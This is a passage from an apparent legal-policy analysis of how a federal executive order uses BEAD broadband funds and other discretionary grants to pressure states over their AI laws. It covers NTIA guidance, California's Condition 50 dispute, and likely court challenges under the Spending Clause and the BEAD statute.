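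The next day, an NTIA spokesperson said that this notice was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer. Lawmakers had asked her about the non-deployment funds and understood her promise to be about those. The spokesperson said NTIA would address other uses "once NTIA has a better sense" of what the new round will cost. The agency could make a rough estimate when states finish checking their lists, around the end of 2026, but it will not know the actual cost until the bids come in the following spring.

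State officials welcomed the construction round but had hoped for more. Jeff Lopez, who runs New Mexico's broadband office, was "cautiously optimistic", though he was unsure whether underserved locations would qualify. Bree Maki, his counterpart in Minnesota, was disappointed that NTIA had not yet answered her requests to help companies that had already won awards. Component prices had risen since those companies bid, and she wanted to use some of the remaining money to give them more support.

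Senators responded in late September with a letter pressing NTIA to say what it would approve. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat who helped negotiate the broadband provisions of the 2021 law, signed it with two other Democrats, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Mark Warner of Virginia. Two Republicans, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Collins, also signed, as did Angus King, the independent from Maine. They called the new round "a worthy goal" but thought NTIA could release the non-deployment funds in parallel. They named workforce training, telehealth and technical help for rural small businesses as uses with bipartisan support.

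In December 2025, Fischer had already led a bipartisan request for clarification, and 164 state legislators had asked Commerce to release each state's full allocation. In early September 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also noted that NTIA had not issued the guidance.

No report of further guidance had appeared by early December. On 13 November, Hearn (2026) reported in *GOP Sen. Ernst Takes a Final Shot at Wasteful BEAD Spending* that Senator Joni Ernst, a retiring Iowa Republican, had demanded that BEAD money be tied to "specific, auditable deliverables" that directly help connect unserved locations. That standard would make any such guidance narrower, leaving little room for digital literacy classes or telehealth.

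### Why more construction means a smaller threat

The administration's broadband policy works against its AI policy because the mandatory penalty covers only non-deployment funds. Each dollar of the $21 billion that NTIA moves into construction reduces the amount the administration can withhold from states over their AI laws by a dollar.

How much the threat shrinks depends on the cost of the new round, and estimates vary widely. An NTIA slide deck obtained by Broadband Breakfast lists about 477,000 locations but labels the state totals tentative. At the existing construction plans' average cost of about $4,800 per location ($18.2 billion for 3.79 million locations), the round would cost about $2.3 billion. The Advanced Communications Law and Policy Institute (ACLP) at New York Law School first estimated that NTIA could spend between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion on roughly 1.1 million locations.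 It also calculated a cost of $5.3 billion if NTIA covers both unserved and underserved locations (Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*).

| Estimate | Cost of the new round | Left for other uses | Reduction in the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's tentative count, at the average cost so far | About $2.3 billion | About $18.7 billion | 11 percent |
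| ACLP, unserved and underserved locations | $5.3 billion | $15.7 billion | 25 percent |
| ACLP, top of its first range | $9.3 billion | $11.7 billion | 44 percent |

NTIA's count is probably the best guide, because its notice refers almost entirely to unserved locations and NTIA decides which ones qualify. By that count, the September notice removes only a small part of the threat. It could remove more in a state with many newly eligible locations and little leftover money. It would also remove more if NTIA agreed to requests like Minnesota's, since extra support for existing projects would also be construction spending.

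This reasoning depends on a narrow reading of "non-deployment funds". If NTIA adopted the looser reading, which covers all the remaining money, it could try to exclude listed states from new construction too. Even under the narrow reading, it could attach conditions to construction money, because section 5(a) tells it to set conditions on all the remaining funds. Lopez said the new round runs under a different legal authority from the original bidding, one that gives NTIA more freedom. NTIA might try to use that freedom to add an AI condition, but doing so would go beyond what the order requires.

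For now, NTIA's delay weakens the threat more than the new construction does. A financial penalty gives a state a reason to change its laws only if complying states get something that listed states don't. As long as NTIA releases no non-deployment funds, a state that has repealed its AI laws is no better off than California. The delay also hurts Republican states that the administration doesn't want to punish, which helps explain why Cassidy, Collins, Fischer and Moran have pressed for answers.

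### California takes the money and disputes the terms

In November 2026, California accepted its $1.42 billion BEAD construction grant, to which NTIA had attached conditions on the state's regulation of internet providers. This is the closest thing to a real test of how a large Democratic state responds when NTIA ties BEAD money to state law. However, the conditions did not concern AI, and the grant was separate from the $440 million that section 5(a) could affect.

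NTIA had added the main condition, "Condition 50", to the program's general terms in November 2025. A state that accepts BEAD money must agree not to enforce certain broadband rules against any internet provider that receives some of it. The ban covers rules that directly or indirectly regulate the price or terms of service, and net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat all internet traffic equally, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language*. The ban applies everywhere the provider operates in the state, not only where BEAD pays for the network.

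Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reported that the commitment lasts 14 years and includes laws the state has not yet passed. Most of California's grant was due to go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX, so the condition would cover several of the state's largest providers. Public Knowledge, an open-internet advocacy group that opposes the condition, estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than eleven times the grant.

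Governor Gavin Newsom had until 1 November to decide. Consumer advocates and telecommunications lawyers urged him to refuse, fearing that signing would effectively nullify the state's net neutrality law. On 3 November California became the last state to accept. It also announced that it would stand by its laws (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). Those laws include net neutrality and "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their territory who asks (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

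California and the Commerce Department have signed the same grant agreement but disagree about what it means. The state's Public Utilities Commission told the department in a letter that the agreement's terms were vague and did not override state laws. Two days later, Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that the administration was giving those concerns little weight.

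That disagreement may lead to a direct conflict over the contracts between California and the internet providers. NTIA requires states to copy its language on prices and net neutrality into each contract. In a memo to providers, it warned that omitting or changing the language puts both the contract and the state's entire award at risk, and it told them to report any such contract to a federal program officer. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* quotes an official who called it "very important" that the contracts contain the language. If California includes it, a provider could cite the contract when the state tries to enforce its own rules, but if California leaves it out, NTIA could try to withhold the money.

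The episode suggests that a large state will try to keep both the grant and its laws. California did not repeal anything to get $1.42 billion, so it seems unlikely to repeal an AI law for less than a third of that sum. But it also did not turn down the money, despite advocates' warnings about the cost to consumers. Its letter has not yet been tested, and the state could still comply quietly by never enforcing the disputed rules.

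Section 5(a) would make California's approach much harder to repeat. A state agrees to Condition 50 when it takes the money, so California could sign and argue about the meaning afterward. Under section 5(a), a listed state is ineligible from the start and has nothing to sign, so it would have to change its law, give up the funds or sue. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025), published the day after Trump signed the order, reported that experts saw possible legal problems with the penalty but that it was not certain states would sue.

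## Conditions on other federal grants

Section 5(b) extends the funding threat from broadband to discretionary grants across the federal government. It covers far more money than section 5(a), but its instruction is weaker. NTIA must exclude listed states from non-deployment funds, whereas other agencies only have to review their grant programs and determine whether they "may" attach a condition about AI laws. An agency that did this would comply in full even if it found that it had no such authority, or found that it did and chose not to use it.

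No agency is known to have attached a condition about state AI laws to a grant under section 5(b) by early December 2026. But Bullock considered section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect state AI legislation, because the prospect of losing grants might persuade some states to abandon their bills.

### What an agency could ask of a state

A state with no conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and the order sets no time limit on this condition. A state that already has such a law would have to sign an agreement not to enforce it during the grant's performance period, when the recipient carries out the funded work. If a legislature passed a conflicting AI law halfway through a grant, the agency would have to decide whether the state had broken the condition or could still sign an agreement.

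Section 5(b) covers any law that the Task Force has challenged, so a state could win the lawsuit and still face the condition. Because the agreement must cover "any such laws", a state also could not keep its grant by suspending only the law that the Justice Department had sued over.

The order gives agencies no deadline for their reviews and does not tell them to publish the results. So a state may not learn that an agency has claimed this power until a condition appears in a grant it wants.

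### How much money is at stake

Bullock estimated in December 2025 that state and local governments receive about a trillion dollars in federal grants each year, and that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. By that estimate, discretionary grants total at least $250 billion a year, about twelve times the remaining BEAD funds, which states can receive only once.

The estimate probably overstates what section 5(b) covers, because "discretionary" has two meanings. Bullock uses the federal budgeting meaning, which is money that Congress appropriates each year, as opposed to mandatory programs such as Medicaid. In grant administration, the word describes awards whose recipients an agency chooses. Title I, the main federal program for schools in low-income areas, is discretionary in the budget sense, but a formula determines who gets the money.

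The AI order does not define the term. Executive Order 14332, an August 2025 order on grant oversight, uses the grant-administration meaning. If agencies read the AI order the same way, it would not cover a substantial part of the $250 billion.

Bullock also expected agencies not to put conditions on most of the remaining grants, because Congress never anticipated that agencies would withhold the money over AI laws. The most likely exceptions are programs whose statutes give an agency very broad discretion and programs with a real connection to technology policy.

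### From the AI Action Plan to the order

The White House first proposed the idea in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommends that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related money (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Section 5(b) of the order goes further in almost every respect.

| | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Section 5(b), December 2025 |
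|---|---|---|
| Grants covered | Discretionary programs related to AI | All discretionary programs |
| Who leads | Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office | Each agency, in consultation with the special advisor for AI and crypto |
| Which state laws count | Those that may make the particular grant less effective | Those that conflict with the order's policy |
| Consequence | The agency limits funding | The state must have no such law or agree not to enforce it |
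| Laws the government should tolerate | "Prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation | None named |

The most important change is that, under section 5(b), a state could lose a grant because of an AI law unrelated to the project being funded. Under the plan, an agency would need some reason to think that the state's AI rules would undermine the project. For example, a state that restricted AI in hospitals might make poor use of a grant for medical AI. Under section 5(b), the state could lose a grant for repairing bridges because of the same law.

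A critic quoted in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* objected that nobody could tell which funds were "AI-related" or which laws were "burdensome". The order settled which funds were covered by including every discretionary program, but it largely left open which laws counted as burdensome.

The law firm Latham & Watkins compared the plan to the moratorium that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. The non-enforcement agreement has a closer precedent in Cruz's text from that debate. A Senate Commerce Committee document criticizing the text warned that states would lose access to their broadband money unless they certified that they would not enforce AI laws.

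### A hypothetical grant, step by step

Suppose the Labor Department offers states $18 million each, spread evenly over three years, to teach workers to use AI. One interested state has a frontier reporting law that Commerce has not listed and the Task Force has not challenged.

1. **Review.** The department studies the statute behind the program, consults the special advisor, and concludes that it may add an AI condition.
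2. **Notice of funding.** It drafts a public notice that sets out the grant's purpose, who can apply and on what terms, including the AI condition. Under the August 2025 grant order, a senior appointee or designee must approve the notice, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New Executive Order Calls for Reforming Federal Grant Oversight*.
3. **Application.** The state's workforce agency applies. With no list or lawsuit to go by, it has to ask the department whether the reporting law conflicts with the order's policy.
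4. **Award.** The department says that it does, selects the state anyway, and sends an award document with a non-enforcement agreement. A state official signs both.
5. **Performance period.** For three years, the state does not enforce the law, although the law stays on the books.
6. **Expiry.** The state can enforce the law again, unless it has accepted another grant with the same condition.

The condition has to appear early in this process. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on AI governance through grant notices, points out that agencies can rarely add new rules once funding has begun. States' existing grants are therefore safer than their future ones, but not completely safe. According to Manatt's *President Trump Signs Sweeping Executive Order Asserting Heightened Control Over Federal Grants*, federal rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities"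 if the award's terms and the law allow it. An agency might try to end a grant on that ground and offer a new one with an AI condition.

The agreement would also give AI companies less protection than a repeal. Section 5(b) refers to enforcement during the performance period and does not address what happens afterward. A state might therefore penalize a company after the grant ended for violations committed during it, unless the agreement ruled this out. Because of that risk, a cautious company would probably keep complying with the state law.

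### Who can bind a state

Condition 50, the BEAD term on net neutrality and broadband prices, is the best available model for a non-enforcement agreement. NTIA (2025) wrote it to cover the state "and any agency, instrumentality, or subdivision thereof", which would include an attorney general's office and city governments. In *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a May memo to internet providers, NTIA maintained that each state had made this commitment by signing the program's general terms.

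State law largely determines whether one official's signature can bind all these bodies. A governor or agency head can usually accept a grant and promise how their own staff will act, but many state constitutions let only the legislature suspend a statute. An agreement would be legally stronger if the legislature had approved it or authorized the official to make it.

Attorneys general are a particular problem for the federal government because voters in 43 states elect them separately from the governor. Colorado's original SB 205 left enforcement to the attorney general, and California's SB 53 does the same for its publication and reporting duties. If a governor's workforce agency signed the agreement in the Labor Department example, an attorney general from another party might refuse to honor it. The federal agency could avoid this by requiring the attorney general to sign too, but then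 either official could block the grant.

New York accepted such a clause without conceding that it changes the law. The state's Affordable Broadband Act caps what providers can charge low-income households, and Condition 50 appears to cover it. Governor Hochul nevertheless promoted the act and the state's BEAD award in the same press release in April 2026. When Broadband Breakfast asked about the act, the state's broadband office said providers "must follow all applicable laws", including the act. California took a similar position when it accepted its award in November.

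### Private lawsuits

A non-enforcement agreement would not necessarily stop private lawsuits. The state makes the promise in section 5(b), and residents who sue companies under state law are not parties to it. Whether this matters depends on the law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53's publication and reporting duties, so a promise that bound that office would suspend enforcement of those duties. Employees could still sue under the law's whistleblower protections. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, also lets injured users sue, so companies would still face claims for damages if the state stopped enforcing it. To prevent those claims, the legislature would have to amend the law.

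A federal agency might argue that state courts are part of the state and that hearing such a case counts as enforcement. That would be an ambitious reading of a grant agreement, because it would in effect let a state official give up other people's legal claims in return for federal money.

AI companies might also struggle to use the agreement in their own defense. NTIA solved this problem for internet providers by making states copy the promise into each provider's contract, which it says creates "an enforceable contractual right". Most AI companies would have no contract under a job-training or transportation grant, so a company sued by the state would have to persuade a court that the state and the federal agency intended their agreement to give the company rights. Courts are often reluctant to find that in government contracts.

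### If the state enforces the law anyway

Breaking the agreement would not invalidate the state law. The federal agency would have to act, usually by withholding payments, refusing to cover certain costs, or ending the grant. It could also reject the state's later applications. In the Labor Department example, a state that resumed enforcement after the first year could lose the remaining $12 million. The Justice Department could ask a court to enforce the agreement, but ending the grant would probably be easier.

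The agreement therefore lets a state enforce its law if it gives up the grant money. A large state might give up $12 million to enforce a law it considers important, but the choice would be much harder if dozens of agencies added the same condition, since one enforcement case could then endanger all of those grants at once. The grants would also end at different times, so a state might never have a year when it could enforce the law without losing money.

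A grant condition can also influence a state before the state accepts it. California lawmakers dropped a bill on broadband prices after a warning from NTIA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025). Dropping a bill is easier for a state than repealing or suspending a law, and the same is probably true of AI legislation.

### What agencies have done so far

In March 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray still described conditions on federal grants as a possible result of the order. The grant terms that agencies issued that spring show little sign of such conditions. In April, four months after Trump signed the AI order, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2026) revised its standard terms to reflect changes in statutes, regulations and executive orders. It added one term on drones and another on the August 2025 grant order, but none on state AI laws. In May, the Justice Department's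 grant-making arm, the Office of Justice Programs (2026), issued its own list of mandatory conditions. The list covers matters as minor as encouraging policies against texting while driving, but it appears to include no condition on state AI laws.

Agencies can also set AI conditions outside their standard terms. They publish a separate notice for each program and can add special conditions to it, so an AI condition in a small program could easily go unnoticed. An agency could also act without a written condition. The August 2025 order has senior appointees or their designees review individual awards as well as notices, and one of them could reject a state's application because of its AI laws, possibly without the state ever learning why.

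The administration has been quicker to use grants against states on other issues. DHS has twice tried to attach immigration conditions to its grants, and a federal court in Rhode Island blocked the second attempt on 9 November, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt*, 2026). A general reluctance to pressure states through grants therefore probably doesn't explain the lack of AI conditions.

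Agencies may find an AI condition harder to justify. For Condition 50, NTIA relied on its statutory power to issue rules that ensure "timely and effective" broadband projects. It argued that price limits and net neutrality rules make providers more likely to abandon BEAD projects by reducing their income and raising their costs. In an October 2025 speech, Roth likewise argued that rural networks depend on stable regulation and predictable economics. The Labor Department would have to explain how a law that makes AI developers publish safety frameworks interferes with teaching people to use AI. It is hard to see how such a law would interfere with a grant to repair bridges.

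## Whether courts would uphold the funding conditions

No court has ruled on section 5, because no agency has yet used it against a state. In December 2025 Bullock said "no one knows for sure" whether the administration could legally withhold BEAD money over AI laws, though he thought states would have at least a decent chance in court. The states' arguments that withholding the money is unlawful are fairly strong, but the BEAD statute lets judges overturn NTIA's decisions only in rare cases.

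### The ruling on transportation grants

The closest precedent is *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation* (2025), a case about immigration conditions on transportation grants. In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to take "any lawful actions" to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy then told his department to require such cooperation "to the maximum extent permitted by law". By spring, the department was adding a clause to its grant agreements that required recipients to cooperate with federal immigration officers. According to the states, department staff sometimes demanded quick signatures and warned that delay could put all of a state's transportation funding at risk.

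Twenty states, including California, Colorado and New York, sued before signing any agreement that contained the clause. Chief Judge John McConnell of the federal district court in Rhode Island blocked it temporarily, and on 4 November 2025 he ruled for the states on three grounds:

- The department had no authority to impose the clause. Some transportation statutes let it add grant terms of its own, but McConnell held that these had to relate to the program.
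- The decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably made or explained. The department had relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- The clause violated the Spending Clause, the constitutional provision that lets Congress spend money and limits the conditions on grants to states. It had no reasonable relationship to transportation projects, its purpose was to coerce states, and it was probably too vague.

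The government mainly argued that the clause only required states to obey existing federal law. McConnell rejected this because federal law does not require states to help with civil immigration enforcement.

The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on 2 January 2026 but did not pursue it. ENR's *DOJ Abandons Appeal, Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions* describes the limits on the Transportation Department as "settled law", but they are settled only for that department and the states that sued it. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and because the government dropped the appeal, no higher court has endorsed McConnell's reasoning.

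| | Transportation grants | Leftover BEAD money |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must do | Help enforce federal immigration law | Have no AI law on the Commerce list |
| Money at risk | All of the department's grants, including continuing programs | A one-time sum |
| Where states can sue | Rhode Island, among other places | Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Applies | Does not apply to NTIA's BEAD decisions |
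| When a judge can overturn the decision | When it is unlawful or unreasonable | According to the statute, only for corruption, fraud, partiality or misconduct |

The cases are most alike in substance, because in both a president told agencies to use infrastructure money to change state policy in another field. The procedural differences favor the government.

### Whether NTIA has the authority

The states' basic argument is that Congress decided how to divide the BEAD money and did not let NTIA change a state's share because of its AI laws. The statute, codified as *Grants for broadband deployment*, gives each state at least $100 million. It distributes 10 percent of the total according to each state's share of unserved locations in high-cost areas, and the rest according to its share of all unserved locations.

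A state still needs NTIA's approval to use its allocation. NTIA must check whether the spending in the state's final proposal falls within the permitted uses, is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the law. If NTIA approves the proposal, it "shall make available" the remainder of the state's allocation. NTIA had approved every state's plan by summer 2026, so a state could argue that the agency already owes it the leftover money.

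The statute also lists reasons for taking back money NTIA has awarded, such as poor performance and wasteful or fraudulent spending. Passing an AI law is not one of them, but the list does not exclude NTIA's powers under other laws.

The government could reply that the leftover spending lacks NTIA's approval. The agency cancelled its earlier approval of non-deployment uses in June 2025, and the plans it approved later covered construction. The government could also cite NTIA's power to issue guidance that is "necessary or appropriate" for the program, and the breadth of the term "public interest". A state would answer that NTIA must judge whether the proposed *use* of the money is in the public interest, and that a digital skills class is no less useful because the state also regulates chatbots.

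The order claims that conflicting state AI rules threaten broadband. The best argument for this is probably that if state rules kept useful AI services off the market, fewer households might pay for fast internet, and rural networks would earn less. State rules could also raise internet providers' costs by restricting the AI they use to manage their networks or deal with customers.

Bullock finds the claimed connection hard to take seriously because he cannot see how transparency requirements for AI companies would significantly affect a provider's ability to build a network. The demand argument is weak for such laws, since a developer can publish a safety framework and still sell its model in the state. NTIA would have a better case if it penalized states only for laws that affect internet providers, or withheld only money that a state planned to spend on AI. But the order directs it to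 deny listed states all non-deployment funds, as far as the law allows.

Appeals courts have disagreed about how much authority general statutory language gives an agency. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department attached immigration conditions to a police grant that Congress distributes by formula. The department relied on provisions about reporting information, coordinating with other agencies and complying with "all other applicable Federal laws". In *City of Providence v. Barr* (2020), the First Circuit held that these provisions did not authorize the conditions. McConnell had to follow that decision because the First Circuit is the appeals court that covers Rhode Island.

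The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the conditions on the same grant in *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020). This is the most useful appellate decision for the administration because it shows that judges may let an agency add a politically contested condition to a formula grant without explicit permission from Congress. The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement, and neither decision binds the court in Washington. The Second Circuit could also connect the conditions to federal immigration statutes, whereas NTIA has no comparable federal AI statute to cite.

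### What the Spending Clause allows

Congress can offer states money in return for doing things that it could not order them to do. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Department to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost. The Supreme Court set out several requirements:

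- The spending must serve the general welfare.
- The condition must be unambiguous, so that states know what they are agreeing to.
- The condition should relate to the federal interest in the program.
- It must not lead states to violate another part of the Constitution.
- The financial pressure must not be so great that it becomes compulsion.

Section 5(a) would probably meet the general welfare requirement, on which courts defer to Congress. It also would not make states act unconstitutionally, because nothing in the Constitution requires a state to regulate AI. The other requirements would be harder for the government to meet.

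The clear-notice rule comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A federal statute on grants for people with developmental disabilities included a "bill of rights", which residents of a Pennsylvania institution tried to enforce. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not stated clearly enough that states taking the money also accepted these obligations. It also warned against imposing surprise conditions on states after they join a program.

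Both parts of *Pennhurst* help the states. They joined BEAD and learned their allocations by June 2023, two and a half years before the order. The order does not define "onerous", so a state could not have known which laws would cost it money. Publishing the Commerce list would tell a state which of its existing laws to repeal, but the state would still have to guess whether a replacement would also be considered onerous. The government would add that the condition applies only to money states have not yet received, as it argued in the transportation case.

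Courts may also decide that an agency cannot supply the clarity that Congress left out. In *West Virginia v. Department of the Treasury* (2023), a group of states with Republican attorneys general challenged a pandemic aid law that restricted their tax cuts. The Eleventh Circuit held that the restriction was too unclear and that the Treasury could not fix it by writing a rule. The case against NTIA is stronger in one respect, because Congress mentioned taxes in the pandemic law but never mentioned AI in the BEAD statute.

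The requirement that a condition relate to the program is a less reliable ground for challenging the conditions, even though the link between AI laws and broadband is weak. In *Dole* the Court readily accepted that a drinking age was related to highway safety, and it has never struck down a condition solely for being unrelated.

Coercion is the states' weakest argument. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven Supreme Court justices found it unconstitutional to threaten states with the loss of all their existing federal money for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, if they refused to expand it. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". Leftover BEAD money is a much smaller share of a state's budget than federal Medicaid money.

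| | Money at stake | Share of one year's state budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dole* | 5 percent of certain highway funds | Less than 0.5 percent | Upheld |
| *NFIB* | All federal Medicaid funds | More than 10 percent | Unconstitutional |
| Section 5(a), California | About $440 million, once | About 0.15 percent | No ruling |
| Section 5(a), Colorado | Up to about $410 million, once | About 1 percent | No ruling |
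| Section 5(a), Wyoming | About $174 million, once | 3 to 4 percent | No ruling |

The Colorado and Wyoming figures assume that half of each state's allocation is left over, and the shares are rough. Even Wyoming would lose much less than the states in *NFIB* stood to lose, and only once. But Roberts also wrote that a condition looks more like pressure when it doesn't govern how a state uses the money, and the AI condition doesn't. McConnell found the immigration clause coercive without calculating its share of any state's budget, but another judge might want that calculation.

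### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

If the Administrative Procedure Act applied, states could make a strong case that the penalty was arbitrary. The order requires NTIA to conclude that state AI laws threaten broadband, so the agency would have trouble showing that it reached that conclusion through its own reasoning. States could also argue that NTIA ignored the plans they had made for the money.

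But subsection (o) of the BEAD statute exempts "any action taken or decision made" by NTIA's head under that section from the Administrative Procedure Act's main requirements. Bullock expects this to make NTIA's decisions harder to challenge as arbitrary. McConnell's second holding would therefore probably not help states challenge BEAD funding conditions.

States might avoid the exemption by suing over the Commerce list instead. The Secretary of Commerce compiles the list under section 4 of the order, so the list is arguably not a decision by NTIA's head under the BEAD statute. The Commerce Department would probably argue that the list has no legal effect until NTIA acts on it. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), however, the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge one agency's opinion because it affected what another agency could do. A listing that automatically made a state ineligible would be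 similar.

The funding conditions are also open to a procedural objection under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Subsection (o) does not exempt BEAD from the act. In a decision printed in the Congressional Record (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) treated NTIA's June 2025 restructuring notice as a rule. According to the law firm Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule* (2025), the GAO did so because the notice changed the rights and obligations of states and applicants. A notice that disqualified states over their AI laws would seem to be a rule for the same reason. The objection is more useful to Congress than to states, because the act bars most lawsuits over compliance. Congress could vote to disapprove the notice, but Trump could veto the resolution.

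### How the BEAD statute limits judges

Subsection (n) is a bigger obstacle. It sends challenges to the federal district court in Washington and requires the judge to affirm NTIA's decision unless one of these applies:

- someone obtained the decision through corruption, fraud or "undue means"
- NTIA's head was corrupt or actually partial
- NTIA's head was guilty of misconduct in refusing to review the record, or of other misbehavior that prejudiced someone's rights

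The BEAD statute's grounds for overturning an NTIA decision do not include a mistake about the law. Their wording closely follows the Federal Arbitration Act, which limits when courts can overturn the decisions of private arbitrators. But that act also lets a court overturn a decision when arbitrators "exceeded their powers", and the BEAD statute omits those words. The government could argue that Congress left them out deliberately, and that a judge must therefore uphold a decision even if NTIA had no authority to make it.

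The states' most promising way around this is a constitutional claim. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though the statute gave the agency's director almost complete discretion over firing. The Court requires Congress to be very clear if it wants to bar such claims, and subsection (n) does not mention the Constitution. A Spending Clause claim might therefore survive where a claim under the BEAD statute would not.

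The government would argue that the constitutional claim was really a statutory one. It could cite *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. States would do better to emphasize *Pennhurst* and the lack of notice than to claim only that NTIA had usurped Congress's power.

States could also bring an *ultra vires* claim, arguing that NTIA acted so far outside its powers that its decision was not made "under" the BEAD statute. McConnell explained that such a claim does not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the exemption in subsection (o) would not necessarily defeat it. Bullock agrees that courts sometimes allow it but calls it a narrow exception. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" and required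 the challenger to show that the agency had violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The BEAD statute does not specifically prohibit AI conditions, so a state would have to rely on the command to "make available" the remainder.

McConnell's reasoning on a similar problem may not apply here. The Transportation Department cited several statutes that send challenges to orders made "under" them to appeals courts. McConnell found that they did not apply because the department had adopted one policy for all its grants without invoking any of those statutes. NTIA's notice would almost certainly invoke the BEAD statute, since the order tells the agency to act consistently with it.

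The court that would hear a BEAD case has already ruled against the administration over another NTIA program. In *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Donald Trump* (2026), a nonprofit challenged Trump's cancellation of digital skills grants that Congress had created in the same 2021 law as BEAD. In its brief, NDIA (2026), the alliance argued that its constitutional claims were not statutory claims under another name. In July, Judge John Bates refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that "the President lacks the power to cancel laws passed by Congress" over policy disagreements, as quoted in Tribble's *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (2026). He also agreed with the administration that awarding the grants on the basis of race was unconstitutional.

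The decision suggests that a judge in Washington may be willing to protect a grant program from the president. But the restrictions in subsections (n) and (o) apply only to BEAD, so Bates did not have to consider them. The case also concerned Trump's attempt to end a whole program, whereas section 5(a) would leave BEAD in place and exclude some states from part of it.

### Other discretionary grants

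Most grants covered by section 5(b) have no equivalent of subsections (n) and (o), so states could challenge an AI condition on all three of McConnell's grounds. The agency might have a stronger argument that it has authority to impose the condition, however, because Congress often gives agencies more discretion over competitive grants than over formula grants.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a competitive police grant that gave extra points to applicants who agreed to focus on illegal immigration or cooperate with federal immigration officers. The court did not consider the extra points coercive because a city could win a grant without them. An agency could similarly give extra points to states without conflicting AI laws. This would be easier to defend than the ban or non-enforcement agreement in section 5(b).

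Bullock thinks the outcome is even harder to predict for these grants than for BEAD, because it depends on the wording of each statute and the purpose of each grant. The coercion argument could also become stronger if many agencies acted together. Bullock's estimate of $250 billion a year in discretionary grants is about 8 percent of all state spending, not far below the share in *NFIB*. The estimate is an upper limit, because much of the money goes to local governments or is distributed by formula.

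### District court or the Court of Federal Claims

The government might also argue that a state has sued in the wrong court. The Tucker Act sends many contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, and the administration has argued that grant disputes belong there. That court can award damages, but it cannot provide preliminary relief while a case is pending or order the government to continue funding a grant, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

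The Supreme Court has partly accepted the administration's argument in emergency orders. In April 2025 it let the Education Department stop paying certain grants, because the district court probably lacked the power to enforce what was essentially a contract. In August it split a dispute over National Institutes of Health research grants between two courts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote. She concluded that challenges to the grant terminations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, while challenges to the agency guidance behind them belong in district court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*.

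By that reasoning, a state should challenge the Policy Notice itself and ask a district court to set it aside. McConnell took this view of the transportation clause. The states wanted him to remove a condition from future agreements they had not signed, so there was no contract to enforce. A state that instead demanded payment of its $440 million would be much more likely to end up in the Court of Federal Claims.

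BEAD states could also argue that subsection (n), which gives the Washington district court "exclusive jurisdiction" over NTIA's decisions, overrides the general rule about contracts because it is more specific. But relying on subsection (n) would make it harder for them to avoid the rest of it, including the instruction that the court affirm almost every decision.

A state could get the AI condition removed in district court and still have to wait for NTIA to release the funds. In March 2026 the First Circuit held that the administration's 2025 pause on federal grants was arbitrary, but also that the district court could not order the government to pay states what it had withheld. The law firm Feldesman points out in *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) that the Court of Federal Claims may be unable to repair the harm either.

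The Supreme Court may soon clarify which court should decide disputes over cancelled grants. On 2 November 2026 the administration asked it to hear *Zeldin v. Climate United Fund*, which raises that question about climate grants. The Court had not responded by 3 December, according to Johansson's *EPA climate grants* (2026). In November it declined to hear a case about research grants at the University of California, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026), but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent.

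### When a state could sue

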